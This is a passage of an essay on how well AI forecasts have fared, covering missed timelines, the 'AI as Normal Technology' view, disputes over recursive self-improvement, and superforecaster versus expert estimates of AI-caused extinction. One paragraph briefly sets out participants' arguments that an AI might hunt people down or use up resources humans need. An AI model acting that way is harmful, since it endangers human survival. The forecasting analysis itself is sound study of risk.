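AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions and finds a worse record. Of the five resolved by September 2026, only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd also found company leaders too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. A forecast that misses its date can still be a better guide than one that puts the event decades away.

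The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean they expect AI to be unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

AI has had no large economic effect so far, which fits their view but is little evidence for it over the alternatives. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, also expected most of the economy to carry on as usual for a while. If both sides would have given ordinary growth in 2026 a probability of about 90%, observing it has a Bayes factor of about 1.

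Their view is also harder to score because it allows for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. *AI 2027* depends on that kind of break. He adds that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and people could test that claim even if AI research does speed up.

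El Louadi is a firmer sceptic. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), he wrote that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, and argued that sixty years without it should make people more doubtful that a catastrophe will come soon. But if self-improvement requires AI that can do AI research, the decades before such AI existed are weak evidence against it. He also cited shrinking annual gains on the MMLU exam, which are unavoidable as scores approach 100%. METR's estimate doesn't describe the runaway process he had in mind, because people still direct the research, but it weakens his claim that AI contributes nothing to its own acceleration.

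### From capability to catastrophe

People who were right about test scores may still be wrong about the economy or human survival. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI, broadly defined, had arrived by 2070. The table compares their answers with their tournament forecasts of extinction caused by AI, and shows how much of the disagreement would remain in that case.

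| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI, without assuming AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

A typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming would raise their estimate to around 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. The rest of the disagreement is about what AGI would do. For example, some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, while others thought it might use up resources that humans need to survive.

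Forecasting records do little to settle this. In the 2025 scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Good overall calibration may not be enough either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which group forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

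We learn even less from the absence of a catastrophe so far. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.02%. Humanity's survival to 2030 would favour the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of only about 1.0002.

Economic forecasts will be easier to check. Bazir reports that the expert panel gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would be a technology that defines the millennium, and a 63% chance that its impact would be at least on the scale of a century's most important technology. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky forecast in 2021 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. Those forecasts are also still unresolved.

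The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for earlier tests of the disagreement about catastrophe. It asked 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%, to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the original tournament's own questions for 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
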